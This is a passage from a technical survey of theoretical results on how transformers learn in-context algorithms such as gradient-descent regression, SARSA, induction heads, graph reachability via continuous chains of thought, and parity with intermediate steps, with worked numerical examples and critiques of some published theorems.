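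The remedy is a continuous chain of thought. The last column of the input holds the current estimate w and a constant 1. The construction scores pair i by the current estimate's error on it, w·xᵢ − yᵢ, and the value matrix copies −ηxᵢ. Averaging the products of score and value over the pairs and adding w gives exactly one gradient step. The network appends the result as a new column and repeats. If n exceeds d by a logarithmic factor, O(log d) steps reduce the error to 1/poly(d).

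Training uses teacher forcing on the correct sequence of estimates, with b as the last target. The theorem is that gradient flow brings the training loss below ε in a time of order log d + log(1/ε), for any ε down to one over a polynomial in d. In the first stage, the eigenvalues of the two trained blocks change almost independently, and each comes close to its value in the construction. The d remaining errors are still large in total, so the proof uses an inequality like Zhang and colleagues' to show that they shrink together in a second stage.

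The starting weights are quite special. All irrelevant blocks are zero, and the two trained blocks share their eigenvectors, have the right signs, and have eigenvalues that stay a constant distance from zero. The weight that multiplies yᵢ is frozen at −1 to remove the freedom to rescale. In experiments with Adam and random starting weights, the blocks that the construction sets to zero still went to zero, and the others took the predicted form, up to a scale and sign that depended on the starting weights.

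A separate theorem covers test time, when the network reads its own estimates. It also covers inputs with a different covariance, provided the eigenvalues stay a fixed margin inside the interval from 0 to 2/η, where gradient descent with step size η converges. Unlike the one-step layer, the network can handle this change because it repeats the update. In one dimension with η = 0.4 and many pairs, doubling the inputs multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.4·4 = −0.6 at each step, so the error shrinks toward zero.

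### Classification with softmax attention

Softmax attention can also perform a variant of gradient descent called normalized gradient descent. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) studies prompts in which each input xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, depending on which side of a hidden plane xᵢ lies. The network has to output the direction θ perpendicular to that plane. Each token holds zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, and the last one holds the current estimate of θ.

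In the construction, the logit of example i is −zᵢ·θ, and the value matrix maps zᵢ to a multiple of itself. With θ = 1 and the one-dimensional examples z = 2, 1 and 0.5, the attention weights are 0.12, 0.33 and 0.55. The example closest to being misclassified, z = 0.5, gets the most attention, and the output is 0.85 times the step size.

The classification loss on the prompt is the average of exp(−zᵢ·θ), here 0.37. Its gradient has size 0.31, which is 0.85 times the loss. The softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials, so it gives the gradient divided by the loss. This matches normalised gradient descent exactly for every prompt. With L layers, the direction of the output approaches the normal of the plane that separates the examples by the widest margin, with an error that shrinks like 1/L.

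Zhang and Cao train a single layer to imitate one step of plain gradient descent, which it can't do exactly because the division is built into the softmax. All weights start at zero. As in Han and Ghoshdastidar's task, the value weights move first. By symmetry the two matrices reduce to two numbers, a value scale C₁ and a query-key scale C₂. If the number of examples n is at least of order d² and the learning rate at most of order 1/n, the two numbers converge exponentially to a unique minimiser within order 1/d of

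C₁ = αe^(σ²/2) and C₂ = 1.

Here α is the step size of the plain gradient step and σ² is the variance of the inputs. The factor e^(σ²/2) is roughly the average classification loss at a random θ, so training replaces the loss, which the softmax divides out, with its typical value.

The trained layer's C₂ is close to 1, its exact value in the construction. The difference does little harm because, with any positive C₂, the layer performs normalised gradient descent on inputs rescaled by C₂. Looping the trained layer L times estimates the direction with an error of order (log n)/(αL) + d/n, up to logarithms, for a broad class of input distributions. Unlike in the tree task, the weights have a finite limit and attention stays spread over all the examples.

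For other classification tasks, the evidence is a construction plus experiments. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) study a task where each unit-length input takes the class of the nearest of several hidden vectors. One linear attention layer can take a gradient step on the usual cross-entropy loss. A softmax layer can take a gradient step in a space of similarity functions, so that examples near the query count far more than distant ones. Its step size is smaller when many examples lie close to the query. In experiments, softmax did better than linear attention on difficult versions of the task. The trained one-layer models behaved much like these constructions, but no one has yet proved that training leads to them.

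### Convergence only near the solution

The convergence theorems above restrict the form of the starting weights but let them be far from the solution. Such results are often called global, meaning that training reaches a global minimum, though not necessarily from every starting point. A local theorem instead assumes that training starts close to the solution.

Liang and Lai (2026) prove a local theorem in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states, chooses actions and collects rewards. SARSA, a classic method, estimates the long-run value of an action as w·φ, where φ is a vector of features of the state and action. After each move, it compares this estimate with the reward received plus a discounted estimate for the next action. It then shifts w along φ in proportion to the difference.

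The attention construction resembles the one for several regression steps. The prompt lists the agent's moves, and the last column holds w and a constant 1. Each move's score is the difference between the two estimates, and the value matrix copies αφ, where α is SARSA's step size. One linear attention layer therefore computes the SARSA update exactly. A similar construction works for actor-critic methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour as well as its value estimates.

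Liang and Lai train the layer to imitate the SARSA update. The optimal weights form a curve, because the layer's two matrices can be rescaled against each other without changing its output. They prove that gradient flow started within a narrow tube around this curve stays inside it and converges exponentially to a point on the curve. The main assumption, which they checked numerically for their own tasks, is that the training tasks are varied enough that every departure from the curve raises the loss. The proof again uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, but they establish it only inside the tube.

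From the feature sizes in the SARSA experiment, with 36 features and a step size of 0.2, I roughly estimate that the tube's radius is at most a few thousandths, while the relevant weights on the curve have a combined norm of at least 4.5. The experiment used Adam and started from small random weights, far outside the tube. After 5,000 random tasks, the cosine similarity between the trained and constructed blocks was 1.000. So the theorem explains why training settles once it is very close to the construction, but not how it gets there from small weights.

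## Two-layer networks, trained one part at a time

The tree theorems and most of the regression theorems are about training a single layer of attention. Some tasks need two layers, because one layer has to gather information before another can look it up. The tree network needed only one layer because each of its columns already held both ends of an edge.

### Why a second layer makes the proof harder

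Suppose a network has to continue the sequence A B … A by finding the earlier A and copying what came after it. In a two-layer solution, the first layer gives each position a copy of the token just before it. The second layer finds a position whose copied token is A and outputs the token at that position, B.

Neither layer is much use without the other. If the second layer spreads its attention evenly, the output is the same whatever the first layer writes, so the first layer's gradient is zero. If the second layer attends less to matches than to other tokens, the gradient pushes the first layer's attention away from the correct token. Likewise, until the first layer has learned which token to attend to, it writes an average of all the tokens so far, and a match with that average carries little information.

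So each layer's gradient depends on what the other layer has already learned, and a proof has to track both at once. The tree proof analyzed its two heads separately, but that doesn't work for heads in successive layers, because the later head's input depends on the earlier head's output.

Theorists mostly avoid the problem by training the layers one at a time or by assuming that the first layer has already formed. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) train them one at a time in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, while Zhu and colleagues assume a finished first layer in their analysis of graph reachability. Both groups also freeze many weights and rely on symmetry, as the tree proof does.

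### A hidden graph that all sequences share

In Nichani and colleagues' task, a hidden graph assigns each position in a sequence at most one parent, which is an earlier position. The graph is the same for every sequence, but a new transition table is drawn for each one. The table gives the probability of each token given its parent's token. Positions without a parent get tokens drawn from the table's long-run frequencies. The last position gets a uniformly random token, and the network has to predict what the table would produce from it.

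The network can store the graph in its weights because the graph never changes. It has to estimate the table from the prompt.

In a six-position example, position 1 is the parent of 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. Positions 1 and 6 have no parent. The sequence A, B, B, A, C, B ends in B, so the network has to predict what B leads to. The positions whose parent holds B are 4 and 5, which hold A and C, so the best estimate from counting is half A and half C. A network that ignored the graph and collected the token right after each earlier B would find B and A.

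### The disentangled transformer

A standard transformer adds each layer's output to a running vector, the hidden state. The contributions overlap, so it is hard to tell what any part of the vector represents. Nichani and colleagues use a disentangled transformer, an idea from Friedman and colleagues, in which each head appends its output to the hidden state instead. The state starts as a one-hot vector for the token followed by a one-hot vector for the position. With 10 tokens, 20 positions and one head per layer, it has 30 entries at the start, 60 after one layer and 120 after two.

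A disentangled transformer can compute exactly what a standard attention-only transformer of the same depth and number of heads can. Let Z be the matrix whose columns are the standard transformer's token and position embeddings. Multiplying the disentangled starting vector by Z gives the standard one. If a standard head has query, key and value matrices Q, K and V, a disentangled head with the attention matrix ZᵀQKᵀZ has the same attention logits. The disentangled vector is longer after the layer, and the wider matrix [Z, VZ] converts it into the standard hidden state. The same argument applies to each later layer. Conversely, a disentangled transformer is a standard one with a hidden state wide enough to keep all the outputs separate.

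The networks are equivalent in what they compute but not in how they train, because merging Q, K and the embeddings into one matrix changes the path of gradient descent.

In the construction, only three blocks of weights are nonzero:

- In the first layer, a block that compares positions has the entry β₁ wherever one position is the parent of the other. Each position therefore copies its parent's vector into a new slot. A position without a parent has equal logits everywhere and copies the average of all positions up to and including itself.
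- In the second layer, a block that compares tokens gives the logit β₂ to each position whose parent slot matches the last token.
- The output matrix reads off the token part of what the second layer copied.

In the example, let β₁ be very large and β₂ = 5. Positions 4 and 5 get a logit of 5, and positions 1 to 3 get 0. Position 6 has no parent, and half of the tokens in its average are B, so it gets 2.5. The output is 0.479 for A, 0.045 for B and 0.476 for C. As β₂ grows, the output approaches one half each for A and C.

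### How the first layer finds the parents

Nichani and colleagues train only the two attention blocks, A₁ for positions and A₂ for tokens, and fix everything else at its constructed value. A₁ starts at zero and A₂ at β₀ times the identity, where β₀ is a tiny positive number. Gradient descent on the population loss first updates A₁ alone, then A₂ alone.

The starting value β₀ has to be positive and very small. The gradient for A₁ is proportional to β₀, so A₁ would never change if β₀ were zero, and a small negative value would push it away from the parents. β₀ has to be very small because the proof replaces the second softmax with a linear approximation near zero.

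Under that approximation, the push on the logit that position i gives to position j depends on

gᵢⱼ = E[ Σ π(s′|s)/μ(s′) · P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) ] − 1,

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens s and s′. Here π(s′|s) is the table's probability of s′ after s, μ(s′) is the long-run frequency of s′, and the outer average is over tables. The ratio π/μ measures how much more often s′ follows s than it occurs in general. The formula averages this ratio over the tokens that actually occur at j and i.

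This form arises because the weak second layer makes the network slightly more likely to predict the token at i whenever the last token matches the token in i's slot. This lowers the loss if the token at i is a likely successor of the token in the slot, as it is when the slot holds the token of i's parent.

If j is i's parent, gᵢⱼ is exactly the χ² mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of how far they are from being independent. Nichani and colleagues prove that for any other j, gᵢⱼ is smaller by at least γ³/(2S), where S is the number of tokens and γ is a constant that limits how small or how uninformative the table's entries can be. Their proof uses the data processing inequality, which implies that a token further away in the graph can't carry more information about i than i's own parent does.

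A small case shows the sizes. Suppose there are two tokens and the table keeps the parent's token with probability q and switches it otherwise. Let q be 0.9 for half of the sequences and 0.1 for the rest. If i and j are k edges apart, gᵢⱼ is the average of (2q − 1)^(k+1), which gives:

| Position j | Value of gᵢⱼ |
|---|---|
| i itself | 0 |
| Parent of i | 0.64 |
| Two edges away (grandparent or sibling) | 0 |
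| Three edges away | 0.41 |

The parent's logit grows fastest and stays ahead until the parent has all but about 1/T of the attention, where T is the sequence length. For positions without a parent, every gᵢⱼ is zero and attention stays nearly uniform.

The example also shows why Nichani and colleagues assume that the tables are uniform on average, which means that, on average, no token is more likely to follow itself than to follow any other token. If q were always 0.9, the value for position i itself would be 0.8, more than the parent's 0.64, and the first layer would learn to copy each position's own token.

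The tiny β₀ makes this stage slow. For a sequence without branches, the proof requires β₀ to be at most of order T^(−3/2), and the number of steps is of order T² log T divided by the product of β₀ and the learning rate. At a fixed learning rate, doubling T, the sequence length, therefore multiplies the number of steps by more than 11. The theorem allows a learning rate large enough to compensate.

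### The second stage and its guarantee

Once the parent slots hold the right tokens, the second layer is easier to analyse. By symmetry, A₂ changes in only one direction, which raises the logits of matching tokens relative to all others. The gradient along this direction keeps its sign until the coefficient of A₂ in that direction reaches the order of log T_eff. Here T_eff is the effective sequence length, defined as T divided by the largest number of leaves in any tree of the hidden graph.

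The theorem states that the final loss exceeds the lowest possible one by at most the order of

log T / T_eff^(cγ)

for some constant c. The lowest possible loss is not zero, since the next token is random even for someone who knows the table. The bound is useful only if T_eff is large. It equals T if each position's parent is the one before it. If position 1 is the parent of nearly every other position, it is about 1 and the theorem gives nothing. No network could do well on those sequences, because almost all their tokens come from the same row of the table and the prompt contains nearly no information about the other rows.

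A second theorem shows that the trained network also works on tables unlike those in training, as long as every entry of the new table is at least γ/S. The hidden graph must stay the same because it is stored in the weights.

When each position's parent is the one before it, the theorem shows that gradient descent turns the network into an induction head. The first layer copies the previous token, and the second attends to every position whose previous token equals the current one. After A B … A C … A, the network predicts B and C with equal probability. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that such circuits underlie language models' ability to learn from their prompts.

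In their experiments, Nichani and colleagues trained all the blocks of a two-layer disentangled transformer at once instead of in stages, starting from zero, on sequences of 20 positions. The trained weights matched the pattern of the construction, and the other blocks were small. On 20 random graphs with three tokens, a position put 0.84 of its first-layer attention on its parent on average. In a standard transformer with feedforward layers, the average attention also followed the graph, except that in a random graph the positions without a parent attended to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly. Joint training can therefore find the same solution, but the theorem only explains how staged training finds it.

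Positions can also have several parents, as when each word depends on the two before it. Nichani and colleagues construct weights for this case with one first-layer head per parent, and the networks they trained ended up with the same arrangement. They had to start training from small random weights so that the heads could become different from one another, and they have no proof that training reaches this arrangement.

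### Searching a graph with continuous thoughts

The other two-layer case is reachability in a directed graph. The prompt lists the edges, two candidate nodes and a root, and the network has to identify the only candidate that can be reached from the root. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) construct weights for a two-layer transformer that solves this task with a continuous chain of thought.

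A discrete chain of thought lists one node at a time, so the network has to choose a branch and may have to return to try another. A continuous thought is a vector, so it can hold the sum of many node embeddings, which Zhu and colleagues call a superposition. In their construction, the c-th thought is the sum of the embeddings of all nodes within c steps of the root, scaled to length one. Each new thought extends the search by one step along every branch, as in breadth-first search.

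For example, a graph might have 10 nodes and the edges r→a, r→b, a→c, b→c and a→e, where r is the root. The other five nodes are unreachable. The first thought holds r, a and b with weight 0.577 each. The second holds r, a, b, c and e with weight 0.447 each.

Each edge in the prompt takes up three tokens: its source, its target and a marker. The first layer has five heads. At every edge marker, one head copies the source from two positions back and another copies the target from one position back, into separate slots of the marker's vector. Two more heads copy the candidates to a marker that precedes the root, and the fifth copies the last thought to a marker that comes just before the answer. A head can look a fixed distance back because shifting a sinusoidal position encoding is the same as rotating it, and the key matrix can contain that rotation. At any token other than its own kind of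 marker, a head attends to the first token of the prompt, whose value is zero.

The second layer needs one head. The current thought is the query and the source slots are the keys, so an edge scores high if its source is already in the thought. The head then adds the edge's target to the thought. The softmax leaves a little attention on the wrong edges, and nodes with several incoming edges get extra weight. A feedforward layer corrects both errors by removing every node whose weight is below a threshold and setting the remaining weights equal.

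One set of weights works for every graph up to a given size if the prompt stays below a chosen length and the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter, the longest distance between two connected nodes. The best known result for discrete chains of thought, by Merrill and Sabharwal, uses a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. No one has proved that discrete chains need that many, so the true gap in steps might be smaller.

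Zhu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on such problems, with solutions of three or four steps. Accuracy was nearly perfect with continuous chains of thought and about 75% with a discrete chain, or 83% with 12 layers, where guessing gives 50%. The attention patterns resembled those in the construction. At the first thought, the heads together gave 2.12 units of attention to an edge with a reachable source and 0.04 to an edge with an unreachable one. But the trained networks attended more to reachable edges at the frontier of the search. By the fourth thought, these edges got 0.61 on average, against 0.29 for reachable edges in general.

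### One number that tracks the search

Gradient descent cannot train the constructed network because the feedforward layer's threshold, like hard attention, is flat almost everywhere. In their later analysis, Zhu and colleagues therefore remove the feedforward layer, use linear attention and fix the value matrix at the identity. They assume the first layer already does its copying and track only the second layer's query-key matrix during training.

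By symmetry, that matrix comes down to two numbers, one for an edge whose source matches a node in the thought and one for an edge whose source doesn't. Zhu and colleagues set the second to zero and track the first, μ, which starts at zero. If the current thought holds K nodes with equal weight, node v gets the output score

(1/√K) · (1 if v is already in the thought, else 0) + (μ/√K) · dᵥ,

where dᵥ is the number of edges into v from nodes in the thought. A softmax over these scores gives the predicted next node.

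The training signal is a single demonstration, one shortest path from the root to the reachable candidate. Training proceeds in stages. At stage c + 1 the network writes c thoughts without supervision, and the loss rewards it for predicting the next node of the path. Under gradient flow, with the labels shuffled in every possible way,

dμ/dt = (α/(n√K)) · (d\* − F(μ)).

Here α is the learning rate, n the number of nodes, d\* the value of d for the demonstrated node, and F(μ) the average of d over the network's predictions. So μ rises while d\* exceeds F(μ) and stops when they are equal. F increases with μ toward the largest d in the graph but never reaches it. If some other node has more incoming edges than the demonstrated node, μ therefore converges to a finite value. Otherwise, μ grows forever, at least logarithmically.

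Zhu and colleagues compare this with a loss that rewards the network for predicting any node reachable by the next step. The gradient of that loss rearranges to the same equation, with d\* replaced by the average of d over reachable nodes only, weighted by the network's predictions. Unreachable nodes have d = 0 and lower F, so this average is always above F, and μ never stops growing.

In the example graph, suppose the thought holds r, a and b. Then d is 1 for a, b and e, 2 for c, and 0 for r and the unreachable nodes. If the demonstrated next node is e, training stops where F = 1. With x = e^(μ/√3), that condition reduces to

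x² = e^(1/√3) + 5 = 6.78,

so μ settles at 1.66. If the demonstrated node is c, which has the most incoming edges, μ diverges. The table follows μ with α = 1 and adds a network whose target is e or c at random.

| Time | Target e | Target e or c at random | Target c | Every reachable node rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.36 | 2.73 | 4.23 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 1.66 | 3.45 | 8.61 | 5.04 |
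| 10,000 | 1.66 | 3.45 | 12.68 | 7.46 |

The random-target case corresponds to a variant in the construction paper where the training target is a node drawn at random from the frontier. In that case μ stays bounded, even though both frontier nodes serve as targets. μ diverges in the last column because the loss there sums the probabilities of all reachable nodes, so the network can bring it to zero without having to predict which node comes next.

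At the limit of 1.66, the network predicts c with probability 0.27, a and b with 0.18 each, and the demonstrated e with only 0.10. The loss is 2.28, down from 2.51 at the start. It can't fall much further, because local structure doesn't distinguish e from the other candidates, and a larger μ would raise the probability of c more than that of e.

### Does a bounded logit explain superposition?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the bound on μ makes the network keep track of several branches. With μ near zero, the network doesn't follow edges at all. With a very large μ, they argue, it selects whichever node has the most incoming edges and may discard the correct path.

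In the simplified network, this is true of the predicted next node but not of the thought, which isn't passed through a softmax. At μ = 1.66 the thought's weights, before scaling, are 0.58 for r, 1.53 for a and b, 1.91 for c and 0.96 for e. As μ goes to infinity, r's relative weight shrinks to zero, but e's doesn't, and the weight of c approaches twice that of e. Zhu and colleagues' expansion theorem holds for any graph and any positive μ. It states that if a thought has positive weight on exactly the nodes within k steps, the next thought has positive weight on exactly those within k + 1 steps. So in this model superposition doesn't depend on the bound. The bound might matter more in a network with softmax attention, which the theorem doesn't cover.

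The condition that μ ends up positive can also fail, for instance if the example gains the edges a→b and b→a and three more nodes, each with incoming edges from both a and b. Only two of the 10 nodes are then unreachable. Most reachable nodes now have two incoming edges, while the demonstrated node e still has one. F is 1.31 at μ = 0, so μ falls and settles at −0.60. The next thought has negative weights on every node except r. Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring F(0) to be below d\*.

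Their proof also assumes by induction that, at stage c + 1, earlier stages have produced a thought with equal weights on all nodes within c steps. The construction's feedforward layer would make the weights equal, but the simplified network has no such layer and produces uneven ones, like those from 0.58 to 1.91 above. The expansion theorem holds for uneven weights, so the search still reaches the right nodes, but the unevenness makes the equation for μ only approximate from the second thought on.

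### From the last thought to the answer

After the last thought, the network reads a marker indicating that the answer comes next. Zhu and colleagues analyse this stage with two trained numbers, μ_A and μ_R, again assuming that the first layer has copied what is needed. The score of node v is μ_A times its weight in the last thought, plus μ_R if v is one of the two candidates. The reachable candidate is the only node that gets both terms.

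Under gradient flow both numbers grow without limit, but their ratio converges:

μ_R/μ_A → λ\* + Δ.

In the training set, λ\* is the smallest weight that any reachable candidate has in its final thought, and Δ is the largest amount by which another node's weight exceeds the reachable candidate's. This ratio gives the widest margin over the strongest wrong answer, and gradient descent is known to tend toward the widest margin on linearly separable data.

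Suppose the training set consists of the thought above, scaled to length one, with e as the reachable candidate. The weight of e is 0.31 and that of c is 0.62, so the ratio μ_R/μ_A is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. With μ_A = 1, e scores 0.93, while c and the unreachable candidate both score 0.62. If μ_R were much smaller, c would score highest because it is the heaviest node in the thought. If μ_R were much larger, the gap between the two candidates' scores would be small relative to the scores themselves. The theorem then guarantees the right answer on any new graph where no node outweighs the reachable candidate by more than Δ.

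### What a trained model did

To test the analysis, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer GPT-2-style model with eight heads per layer, softmax attention and feedforward layers. The 14,785 training problems averaged about 23 nodes and 37 edges. They trained the model with AdamW, a version of Adam, for 150 passes through the data on the first thought and 25 on each later stage. It solved 96.2% of the test problems correctly.

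They measured μ indirectly, as the difference between the second layer's logits for frontier edges and for all other edges. At the first thought, this gap rose and levelled off near 60 after about 125 passes, which fits the bounded case of the theorem. The second thought needed far fewer passes. The gap was also positive for the third and fourth thoughts before the model had trained on them.

With a loss that rewards every frontier node, the gap at the first thought grew much faster and had not begun to level off after 150 passes, also as predicted. But that model got 99.0% of the test problems right, slightly more than the one with the bounded gap. This suggests that good search doesn't need a bounded logit, at least on graphs of this size. A gap of 60 is also so large that, in a single head, the softmax would give the other edges almost no attention. Whether the thought holds several branches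 therefore depends on how evenly the head divides its attention among the frontier edges, which the gap doesn't measure.

The answer stage matched the theory less closely. Stand-ins for μ_A and μ_R rose together, as predicted, but both levelled off after about five passes instead of growing without limit. Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be because the thoughts keep changing during that stage, while the theory holds them fixed.

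How the candidates reached the answer varied with the random seed and the settings. In some runs, the marker before the root copied the candidates in the first layer and the answer marker read them from there in the second, as assumed in the theory. In others, the answer marker attended to the candidates directly in the first layer. In a third group, the continuous thoughts copied the candidates and the answer marker read them from the thoughts. All three routes raise the scores of the two candidates, so the two-number analysis describes their common effect even though the attention weights differ.

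## Tasks that gradient descent learns only with intermediate steps

In the parity task, gradient descent learns nothing unless the training data include the intermediate steps. Each input is a string of d bits with values +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits at k hidden positions, which are the same for every input. If the hidden positions are 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the input is (+1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1), three of the bits at those positions are −1, so the label is −1.

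Anyone who knows the hidden set can easily construct weights that solve the task. One attention head averages the k hidden bits by giving each a weight of 1/k. With four hidden bits, the average is 1, ½, 0, −½ or −1, and the correct labels are +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1 respectively. A feedforward layer can compute this alternating pattern with a number of neurons proportional to k. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer of about this size can solve the task without intermediate steps. Training is harder because it has to find the hidden set from examples.

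### Why the gradient hides the set

With two hidden bits, the label is y = x₁x₂. The product x₁y equals x₂, because x₁² = 1, and x₂ averages to zero. So x₁ has no correlation with the label, even though the label depends on it. Likewise, with k hidden bits, any function that uses fewer than all k of them has no correlation with the label.

This affects every weight of every network. Let f be the network's output, and let the loss be ½(y − f)², averaged over all inputs. The slope with respect to a weight θ is

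average of f·g − average of y·g, where g = ∂f/∂θ.

Only the second term depends on the hidden set. The labels for two different hidden sets have an average product of zero, so the possible labellings behave like unit vectors at right angles to each other. The squares of the averages of y·g, added up over all possible hidden sets, therefore come to at most the average of g². If M sets are possible, the typical signal about the hidden set is at most 1/√M times the typical size of g. For 64 input bits this gives:

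| Hidden bits | Possible sets | Signal relative to g, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,016 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 4.4 billion | 0.000015 |
| 16 | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 32 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With 16 or more hidden bits, the signal is smaller than the relative rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

The bound comes from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017). *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) uses a version of it to prove that training on labels alone fails with finite samples. The theorem covers any differentiable model whose gradients are not too large, with k proportional to d. Training may use a number of loss gradients polynomial in d, each of which may contain a small error. When the number of samples grows exponentially with d, exponentially small gradient errors can be chosen so that the final squared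 error is at least 1 − e^(−Ω(d)), where Ω(d) grows at least proportionally to d. A network that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1, so the trained model can do almost no better.

The guarantee is weaker for polynomially many samples, because the labellings are no longer exactly orthogonal on a small sample. If the gradient errors are of order d^(−ν₂), the number of queries is of order d^(ν₃) and the sample is large enough, the squared error stays above 1 − O(d^(−ν₄)). The required sample size is d^(4ν₁ + 4ν₂ + 2ν₃ + 2ν₄ + 1), where d^(ν₁) bounds the size of the model's gradients. Oddly, the lower bound gets stronger as the sample grows.

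The errors in this theorem are adversarial. Whenever the true gradient is close enough to its average over all hidden sets, the algorithm receives that average instead, which contains no information about the hidden set. Ordinary rounding errors aren't chosen this way. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm has access only to gradients averaged over the sample. Gaussian elimination instead solves the individual examples as a system of equations, and needs only about d samples and d³ steps. Kim and Suzuki also cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent on suitable neural networks can learn parity in polynomial time.

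### One gradient step with supervised steps

Kim and Suzuki split the task into products of two numbers. For the hidden set {1, 2, 4, 5} and six input bits, the chain of thought is x₇ = x₁x₂, x₈ = x₄x₅ and the answer, x₉ = x₇x₈. With 32 hidden bits, the chain has 31 steps.

The transformer has one head, whose attention logits depend only on positions. At each step it averages the earlier values using its attention weights, then applies a fixed function φ with φ(0) = −1 and φ(±1) = 1, such as φ(t) = −1 + 4t² − 2t⁴. If the head splits its attention equally between two ±1 bits, their average is 0 when they differ and ±1 when they agree, so φ returns their product. The construction only needs large logits for the two correct positions at each step, and training has to find those positions.

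At the first step with 64 input bits, all logits are zero, so the head outputs the average of the bits. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of a bit xⱼ depends mainly on the average, over inputs, of the target times xⱼ times the head's output. If xⱼ is one of the two right bits, the target times xⱼ equals the other right bit, which has weight 1/64 in the head's output, so this average is 1/64. For any other bit it is zero. With the φ above, the slope is −0.0018 for the logit of each right bit and +0.00006 for each of the other 62. A single gradient step with a learning rate of 5,400 puts the logits of the right bits about 10 above the rest, and the two bits together then get 99.9% of the attention.

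The signal is this strong because each supervised step is a parity of only two bits, with 2,016 possible pairs instead of 10¹⁸ possible sets. Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier values, so the same update trains all the steps. Kim and Suzuki prove that, for any hidden set, one gradient step from zero is enough with high probability if the number of samples is at least of order d^(2+ε) for some ε > 0. At test time the network writes the whole chain itself, and its largest error is O(d^(−ε/8)). Errors don't build up much along the chain because φ is flat at −1, 0 and 1, so it maps a slightly wrong average to a nearly exact product.

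With about d^(11+ε) samples and the same gradient errors, training on labels alone provably needs more than roughly d^(ε/4) queries to get its loss below ½. For d = 64 and ε = 1, that bound is about three queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proven advantage of intermediate steps becomes exponential only with exponentially many samples.

Without teacher forcing, an error in an early step carries into all later ones. Kim and Suzuki handle this with three changes. Steps on the same level of the tree, such as x₇ and x₈, no longer attend to each other, so a chain for k hidden bits runs in log₂ k rounds. The network also processes extra random strings without labels, which are used to detect untrained steps. An untrained step averages many bits to nearly 0, which φ turns into −1, so when a step's outputs on these strings are nearly all −1, a filter blocks the steps that depend on it.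 Finally, they round every weight to the nearest integer after each update. The network then learns one level per update, and training finishes after log₂ k updates.

In experiments with 64-bit inputs, 32 hidden bits and 100,000 samples, Kim and Suzuki used a small learning rate instead of one calibrated step. Training on the final label alone stalled almost immediately at a loss of 0.5, the loss for always answering 0, and a multilayer transformer did no better. Supervising the intermediate steps without teacher forcing or the filter reduced the errors on the chain, but the final answer never improved, because the last step is a guess until all earlier levels are correct. The network solved the task when training included either teacher forcing or the filter.

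### Counting samples instead of gradient queries

Wen and colleagues ask how many examples training needs. Their bits are 0 or 1, and their chain adds one hidden bit at a time, modulo 2. If the hidden bits are in positions 1, 2 and 4 and the input is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the chain is 0, then 0 + 1 = 1, then 1 + 1 = 0.

The negative result relies on limited memory. A learner that never sees the intermediate steps has to combine information from many examples to find the hidden set, and it can store that information only in the network's weights. If the input has n bits and the weights hold well under nk bits, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with k. The theorem covers only stochastic gradient descent that makes a constant number of passes over the data.

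With the chain in the training data, a one-layer transformer reaches perfect accuracy after a constant number of gradient steps on about n samples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof has three phases, and the feedforward layer moves first, as the output weights did in Han and Ghoshdastidar's task:

1. With uniform attention, the feedforward weights become correlated with the next hidden bit. Once the running total is known, that bit is the only one related to the next total.
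2. This correlation gives the attention a useful gradient, and nearly all of its weight moves to that bit. For every step, the final attention weights differ from the ideal ones by less than 1/n⁸.
3. The feedforward layer learns to combine the running total with the bit that the head has selected.

Phase 1 fails without the chain, because no single bit is correlated with the final answer if k is above 1.

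The theorem holds only for very long inputs, because it requires the number of hidden bits, k, to lie between n/log⁵(n/δ) and n/log⁴(n/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For n = 100,000 and δ = 0.1, with natural logarithms, the upper limit on k is 2.7.

The experiments show the same contrast on much shorter inputs. With 100 input bits and up to 10 million samples, a one-layer, one-head transformer without the chain failed when there were four or more hidden bits. With the chain, it learned every size tested, from 20 to 100 hidden bits, and the number of samples it needed grew about linearly with that number.

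Transformers can learn small parities without intermediate steps if they train on the same data repeatedly. Wen and colleagues trained transformers on parities of six hidden bits among 20 input bits, using 10,000 examples, about 1% of all possible inputs. Most of the networks reached perfect accuracy within 1,000 passes without the chain, while five passes were enough with it. A four-layer network without the chain also succeeded on 50,000 examples but failed on a million, which is consistent with Kim and Suzuki's lower bound getting stronger as the sample grows.

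### Majority is easier than a 2025 theorem suggests

The majority task has the same format, but the label indicates whether most of the hidden bits are +1. In *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) state that gradient descent can't learn this task either. They describe the same one-layer transformer as Kim and Suzuki, but their theorem covers any differentiable model with bounded gradients. They claim that after polynomially many gradient queries, the squared error stays above 1 − O(d^(−c)), where the constant c depends on the sample size, the gradient errors and the number of queries, and that with exponentially many samples, it stays above 1 − e^(−Ω(d)).

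These bounds can't be right as stated. If half of the bits are hidden and d is large, the majority of all bits agrees with the majority of the hidden bits about 75% of the time. So a fixed rule that outputs +½ or −½ according to the majority of all bits has a squared error of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 2.25 = 0.75, without any training.

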